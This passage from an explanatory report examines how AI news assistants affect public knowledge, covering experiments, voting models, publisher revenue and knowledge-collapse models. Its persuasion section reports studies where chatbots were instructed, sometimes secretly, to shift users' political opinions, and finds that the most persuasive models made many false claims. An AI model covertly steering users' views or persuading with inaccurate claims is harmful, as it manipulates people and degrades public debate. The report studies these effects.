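In the last of the Dutch experiments, 159 people used a voting advice application with either a chatbot or extra information that they could open with a click. Those who could click requested information more often. Ratings of the tools were about equal between the two groups, and between people with more and less political sophistication. For a light news consumer, a button marked "What does this mean for me?" may work better than an empty text box, even if the chatbot behind it is the same.

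### What people remember and whether they keep trying

Most of these experiments tested people right after they used the chatbot. The California study comes closest to a delayed test of news knowledge, and after a week its chatbot users did no better than its guide users. About a fifth of the participants did not return for the second quiz, and they were younger than those who did. But similar numbers dropped out of both groups, so dropout probably does not explain why the chatbot users' advantage disappeared.

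People could keep using the chatbot or guide between the two quizzes. Those who went back to the chatbot scored about 9 percentage points higher than other chatbot users on the second quiz. Those who went back to the guide did not score reliably higher than other guide users, but an AI model rated their explanations of how they planned to vote 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale.

Chatbots may therefore help people remember facts, and longer texts may help them build arguments, which would fit the results of Mittal and colleagues. But people chose whether to go back, and those who did may have been more interested in the vote. The results justify running an experiment, but they don't show what repeated use does. The English pupils who remembered more history with notes than with a chatbot fit the same pattern.

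Using AI may also affect how people cope without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 Americans, two using fraction problems and one using reading comprehension questions. One group solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

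| Final three problems | Correct after using AI | Correct without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first experiment, the researchers excluded people who could not solve at least 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment excluded people based on a test without AI, and the difference in correct answers fell from 16 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance. The reading experiment used a similar early test, but it had only one question, and the researchers analysed only 168 people.

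In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. This group got 65% of the final problems right, compared with 77% for people who never had AI. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, about the same as people without AI. All these groups had performed similarly on the early test. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less willing to make an effort from the start.

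Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make working alone feel harder by changing people's sense of how long a task should take. People without AI may also have done better because they had more practice. The experiments do not show that AI makes people less able to follow the news, because participants read no news and did the final problems minutes after losing access to the AI.

The reading result is still relevant because finishing a long article on a difficult subject takes some persistence. People who get used to asking a chatbot for the main point may give up on such articles sooner. Heavy news consumers have more practice with long articles, while light consumers may start using AI before they develop the habit. That could widen the gap, but nobody has tested it. Researchers would need to give people a news chatbot for some months, then take it away and measure how much they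 read and understood without it.

### When nobody tells people to ask

In all these experiments, researchers gave people a reason to use the chatbot. Participants in "Search or Chat?" had to enter at least one question or search before they could continue, and those in the nutrition study had to spend at least ten minutes a day on the subject. The British trial gave people topics to research. The experiments therefore measure processing, or L in the accounting rule, and provide little evidence about selection. A person who would never have asked about immigration learned about it because researchers had them ask. Even if light and heavy news consumers learned equally in an experiment, their gains in ordinary life would differ, because heavy consumers use chatbots more for news.

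At the end of the first survey in the California study, people could choose to find out about another proposal. Of the chatbot users, 11.6% clicked to do so, compared with 6.8% of guide users. Chatbot users also spent about 20 seconds longer looking for answers to a question of their own. A chatbot may therefore make people more curious once they have started using it.

The effect did not last, though. In the following week, the researchers sent everyone a link and a reminder. About 14% of chatbot users and 13% of guide users went back, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chatbot users who returned were more likely than those who did not to get information from traditional media (51% against 39%).

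An important event can lead people who don't usually ask chatbots about news to do so. In the British survey that accompanied the trials, 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. That is about three times the share of British people who used a chatbot for news in an average week in early 2026, although the questions differed. An election gives people a decision and a deadline, which may do more than a better chatbot to get light news consumers to ask a question.

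## What widespread use of AI for news would do to public knowledge

Few people rely mainly on AI for news, so existing studies show its effects on individuals while nearly everyone around them still gets news elsewhere. If most people got their news through a few assistants, there would be other effects that testing individuals cannot measure. One mistake could mislead millions of people at once. Publishers could lose the income that pays for reporting, people could stop following the same stories, and the companies behind the assistants could influence what much of the public believes.

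### When everybody relies on the same assistant

A 1785 theorem about majority voting, by the French mathematician Condorcet, helps explain the danger of shared mistakes. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its advantage grows with the size of the group.

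Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question with two possible answers, such as whether a pension reform will cut payments to current retirees. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, about 61 of them are right. The majority is right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only if at least 51 people make a mistake.

Now suppose that all 101 people ask the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and believe the answer. Each person is much better informed than before, and the gap between heavy and light news consumers has disappeared. But whenever the assistant is wrong, everybody is wrong, so the majority is now right only 90% of the time, and the group is five times as likely to make the wrong decision as before.

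The harm depends on how many people copy the answer. In the table, everybody else still has an independent 60% chance of being right.

| People who copy the assistant, out of 101 | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 or more | 90% |

A group benefits when a few members copy the assistant, because they add some well-informed votes and the others can still outvote them when the assistant is wrong. Once about 30 people copy it, the others can rarely outvote them. About one person in ten now uses a chatbot for news each week, which on these assumptions is too few to do any harm.

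The best reply to this example is that voters have never been independent. They already watch the same bulletins and talk to the same neighbours, so they already make the same mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much this costs a group:

number of independent voters the group is worth = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two voters' answers, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. At a correlation of 0.1, the 101 voters are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a majority of nine independent voters is right only about 73% of the time. At that correlation, the public would decide better if everybody copied the assistant. A correlation of less than 0.02 is enough to lower the majority's accuracy from 98% to 90%.

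The theorem also requires voters to be right more often than not. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that even for independent voters its conclusion is very unlikely to hold unless the votes of more rational people count for more. If each of the 101 voters had a 45% chance of being right, perhaps because of a widespread myth about the reform, the majority would be right about 16% of the time. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would be much better than that.

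Shared errors are therefore a weaker objection to AI assistants than the first example suggests, as long as the assistants are more accurate than what people would otherwise believe. The danger is greatest when an assistant repeats a false report that other sources would have corrected. Heavy news consumers often notice that such a report is false and tell other people, but they are less likely to notice if they get their news from the same assistant.

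Competition between assistants would help if they made different mistakes. If the public split evenly between three assistants, each right 90% of the time and wrong independently of the others, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But AI companies train their models on much of the same text, and *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) cites a large body of research that found little diversity in the models' answers, so three assistants would probably help less than three independent sources.

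### Who pays for the reporting

AI assistants can get the news right only if somebody has reported it. Most depend on journalism that other companies pay for, and those companies are losing visitors from search engines.

Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for thousands of websites, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article that editors produced from an AI draft, reports that this was twice the previous year's decline. If so, publishers lost about half their search referrals over the two years. By comparison, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* (University of Oxford) describes a survey in which 280 media leaders expected referrals from search engines to fall by 43% over three years.

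Small publishers' search referrals fell 60% over two years, compared with 22% for large publishers, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chatbots did not make up for the loss. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of referrals.

Readership has fallen less than search traffic, though. In the same Chartbeat data, total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year with fewer elections. More people were coming directly, or through apps and emails. More recent figures look worse. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that American visits to top news sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. That is a 30% drop, but the underlying fall is smaller because November 2024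 was the month of a presidential election.

Some publishers have cut back. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% in three years, and Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* that USA Today's owner cut $100 million in costs. AI is not the only cause, since Business Insider's traffic decline is measured from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

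Licensing could replace some of the lost income. In November 2026 the magazine publisher Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Some disputes have also ended in commercial agreements, including the Brazilian newspaper Folha's lawsuit against OpenAI (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). But Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, thinks the big deals are slowing down and that AI companies are moving towards paying when an answer uses a publisher's work.

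Two schemes already work roughly like this. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, report that Google has been quietly expanding one, although some critics are sceptical. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo was the first company to join the other, a collective scheme whose payments depend on how much content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

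Paying publishers according to how often AI assistants use their stories favours stories that many people ask about. A report on a council's budget may matter a lot to a town and still earn almost nothing, because few residents know there is anything to ask. Newspapers could pay for such reports partly because people who bought the paper for the football results helped fund them. Small publishers may have some advantage, however. Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, told the Reuters Institute that they can appear in AI answers when few other sources have the information, particularly on local topics.

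Publishers can also block assistants from reading their sites. Abu-Fadel cites a finding that 48% of major news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's software by late 2023. Blocking protects subscriptions, but it could widen the knowledge gap. Heavy news consumers would still pay for the best journalism, while light consumers who relied on an assistant would get answers based on the sites that didn't block it.

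If reporting disappears, the gap may narrow instead. During the 1959 newspaper strike, better educated people seemed to lose the most knowledge, and heavy news consumers would probably lose the most from newsroom cuts. Light consumers would lose too, because an assistant cannot tell them about a scandal that nobody has uncovered.

### Two models of knowledge collapse

Researchers have used formal models to study how a useful technology could leave a society knowing less, an outcome they call knowledge collapse. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a collapse that happens because AI makes common knowledge easier to get than rare knowledge.

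Peterson simulated 25 people who repeatedly chose between learning in the traditional way, learning with AI using fewer resources, and not learning. He represented the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge at the edges. Traditional learning produced samples from the whole curve. AI produced samples only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, a range that would leave out about 45% of an ordinary bell curve. The latest 100 samples formed the public's picture of the truth. Every ten rounds, a new generation took that picture to be complete and learned from it.

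After nine generations, if AI cost the same as traditional learning, public knowledge was 0.09 away from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI was 20% cheaper, the distance was 0.22, and people's own choices had left them with a narrower view of the world.

The collapse in Peterson's model depends on its assumptions. When Peterson removed generations from the model, rare knowledge still became scarcer, but the problem did not get worse over time. The effect was minimal when AI left out only knowledge more than two standard deviations from the average. It also shrank when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become more valuable. The model only partly fits news, because an assistant that searches the web can find an obscure local story if a reporter has written it.

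*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models why people make the effort to learn. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how pensions work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make an effort to understand their own situation also add a little to the general knowledge that everybody shares, but they don't take this into account because each person's contribution is tiny. AI gives good personal advice, so people make less effort and add less to shared knowledge.

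General knowledge also goes out of date, so it needs constant renewal. If "knowledge" is how precisely the public understands the world, the model works like this:

next knowledge = 1 ÷ (change in the world + 1 ÷ (current knowledge + new contributions))

Suppose current knowledge is 4, new contributions are 1 and the change in the world is 0.05. Next period's knowledge is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 1 ÷ 5) = 4, so knowledge stays the same. If AI halves contributions to 0.5, knowledge falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles at about 2.9.

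General knowledge falls further in the full model, because contributions do not stay at 0.5. Advice about somebody's own pension is less useful if they don't understand pensions, so people make even less effort to learn as general knowledge shrinks. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people react when the reward for learning falls. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66.

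An elasticity of 4 is also the threshold above which general knowledge can disappear. When general knowledge X is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it shrinks in proportion to X², while the effort people actually make shrinks in proportion to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, actual effort shrinks faster than necessary effort, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing. A large stock can survive unless AI advice becomes too accurate. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but some always remains.

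Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity, so their model shows that a collapse is possible, not that it is likely. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, makes a similar point and considers the evidence only partial. That evidence includes a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everybody in the model is identical and that generations do not overlap. The first objection matters for news because heavy consumers differ from light ones. Many heavy consumers follow the news because they enjoy it, and would probably continue whatever an assistant could tell them.

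The model treats general knowledge as a by-product that nobody pays for, but reporters are paid, so licensing fees could keep up the supply of news even if readers made less effort. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help. A separate paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), concludes that replacing specialised local AI systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. An assistant built on a local newspaper's reporting might therefore be worth having alongside ChatGPT, even if it covered much less.

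### Whether people would still follow the same stories

When three networks dominated American evening news, a large part of the country heard the same main stories. According to Peterson, people worried at the time that so few channels would make everybody alike. With social media, the worry was that people would see only what they agreed with. There is some evidence that AI assistants could have either effect.

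Personalized answers could leave people with fewer facts in common. Peterson cites a 2024 study by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, which found that search tools built on language models may reinforce people's existing opinions by picking up clues in how they phrase their questions. According to Abu-Fadel, the Reuters Institute noted that even identical questions can produce different answers and different sources.

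When Xia and colleagues tested browser summaries, Edge toned down the political slant of 53% of right-leaning articles, compared with 28% for Chrome and 19% for Comet. Two people who read summaries of the same article in different browsers could therefore get different impressions of how partisan it was.

But all three browsers toned down slant far more often than they added it, so the summaries became more alike. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes how a few models answering everybody's questions could reduce the number of viewpoints in circulation, and notes that the subjects people hear most about shape political agendas. Even people who never use an assistant could be affected. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article themselves, but the article still contains the model's answer. The same thing happens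 when writers all rely on Google's top results, but AI makes it cheaper to produce such articles in large numbers.

These findings are compatible because people choose the questions and a few models supply the answers. People could differ more in which subjects they know about but less in what they know about each one. Two neighbours might follow few of the same stories, yet make the same points about a reform they had both asked about. That would be bad for public debate, which benefits from shared subjects and different views of them.

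Light news consumers would lose more of the shared news agenda than heavy ones, who would still see the headlines elsewhere. This is a long way off while most people get their news from other sources. An assistant could also put the same main story at the top of everyone's digest, as a newspaper's front page does, but whoever chose the story would have a lot of influence.

### Who could influence the answers

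The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that such influence could be strong. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

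On average, a conversation moved people's opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. A 200-word written message, the closest thing in the study to a slanted news summary, was less effective than a conversation but still moved people by about 7 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that the AI was no more persuasive than the human experts when researchers limited how much information it could give.

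The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors are probably a side effect of making so many claims. People who know little about the subject would catch few of these errors.

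A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that AI has much less influence in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a chatbot that the researchers had built. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to spend the next eight weeks arguing against the user's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

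The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these would have been shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The issue and the participants don't explain why the hidden arguments had so little effect, because the open conversation had a large effect on the same issue with the same kind of participants. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the group never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the difference is probably because the hidden arguments were short. The sentences that mentioned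 basic income came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how a persuasive conversation affects people who have one, which is a question of processing. Velez and colleagues also measured how often such conversations happen, which is a question of selection. Hackenburg and colleagues had warned that people might not be willing to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey.

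Hidden persuasion can also hurt the company behind it. People who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and less willing to go on using it. A company could avoid this by making the chatbot argue less, but then it would persuade people even less. Independent researchers could detect such a campaign by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions.

The experiment may overstate or understate how much a chatbot can change opinions. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also train a model to be persuasive. Even an effect of one percentage point could decide a close election.

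The least informed people are probably the easiest to influence but the hardest to reach through a chatbot. Velez and colleagues expect users who bring up politics to be unusually interested in it, and such people rarely change their minds. A light news consumer who asks only for recipes would hear few hidden arguments. News that users didn't ask for could reach more of these people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the hidden arguments, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested topics to talk about. Within three weeks, the share rose to 60%.

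Search summaries and digests may therefore deserve more scrutiny than chatbot conversations, even though each one has less room to persuade. They can also influence people unintentionally. Edge's summaries toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, and someone who read only the summaries could not notice this.

### Whether the gap itself matters

AI could increase light news consumers' knowledge while widening the gap between them and heavy consumers. Whether that would be a problem depends on what people need public knowledge for.

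One view is that citizens need only a basic knowledge of public affairs. They can follow politics loosely and step in when something goes wrong, which the sociologist Michael Schudson has described as "monitorial" citizenship. Otherwise they can rely on cues, such as which parties or trade unions support a proposal. A nurse who knows that her union opposes a pension reform may vote exactly as she would have after reading twenty articles about it. On this view, it does not matter if heavy news consumers know far more, provided that everybody knows enough to recognise a warning or a cue. An assistant could help, since it can explain in one sentence who supports the reform and why.

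However, warnings only work if they reach people, and an assistant that waits for questions does not give any. Cues also require some knowledge, because a party's support for a reform means little to someone who does not know what the party stands for. And if everybody gets their cues from the same assistant, they are in the same position as the 101 voters who copied one answer.

The opposing view is that people who know more have more influence, so unequal knowledge leads to unequal power. Prior found that greater media choice widened the gaps in both knowledge and voter turnout. Politicians have little reason to worry about people who don't vote or notice what politicians do.

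Suppose a council asks the public whether to close a library or a swimming pool. Half the town are heavy news consumers, and 20% of them respond. The other half are light consumers, and 5% of them respond, so heavy consumers send 80% of the responses. If an assistant doubles both rates, to 40% and 10%, light consumers are better informed and more active than before, but they still send only 20% of the responses. They would gain influence here only if their response rate rose relative to that of heavy consumers.

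Each view is right about a different kind of knowledge. Some information, such as a warning about contaminated water or a measles outbreak, is just as useful however many other people have it. For that kind, it is enough that light consumers learn more, and heavy consumers' larger gains are no reason to object to an assistant. Other knowledge helps people compete for something limited, such as the council's attention or a grant that will run out of money. Light consumers can learn more of this kind and be no better off if heavy consumers learn even more.

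This also changes how the worked example at the beginning looks. When everyone gained, the gap in points grew, but heavy consumers still knew twice as much as light consumers. After levelling down they knew 1.9 times as much, and after levelling up about 1.8 times. An easier or harder test would give different ratios, so the exact figures mean little. But light consumers did best after levelling up, both in their own score and in their share of what the two groups knew.
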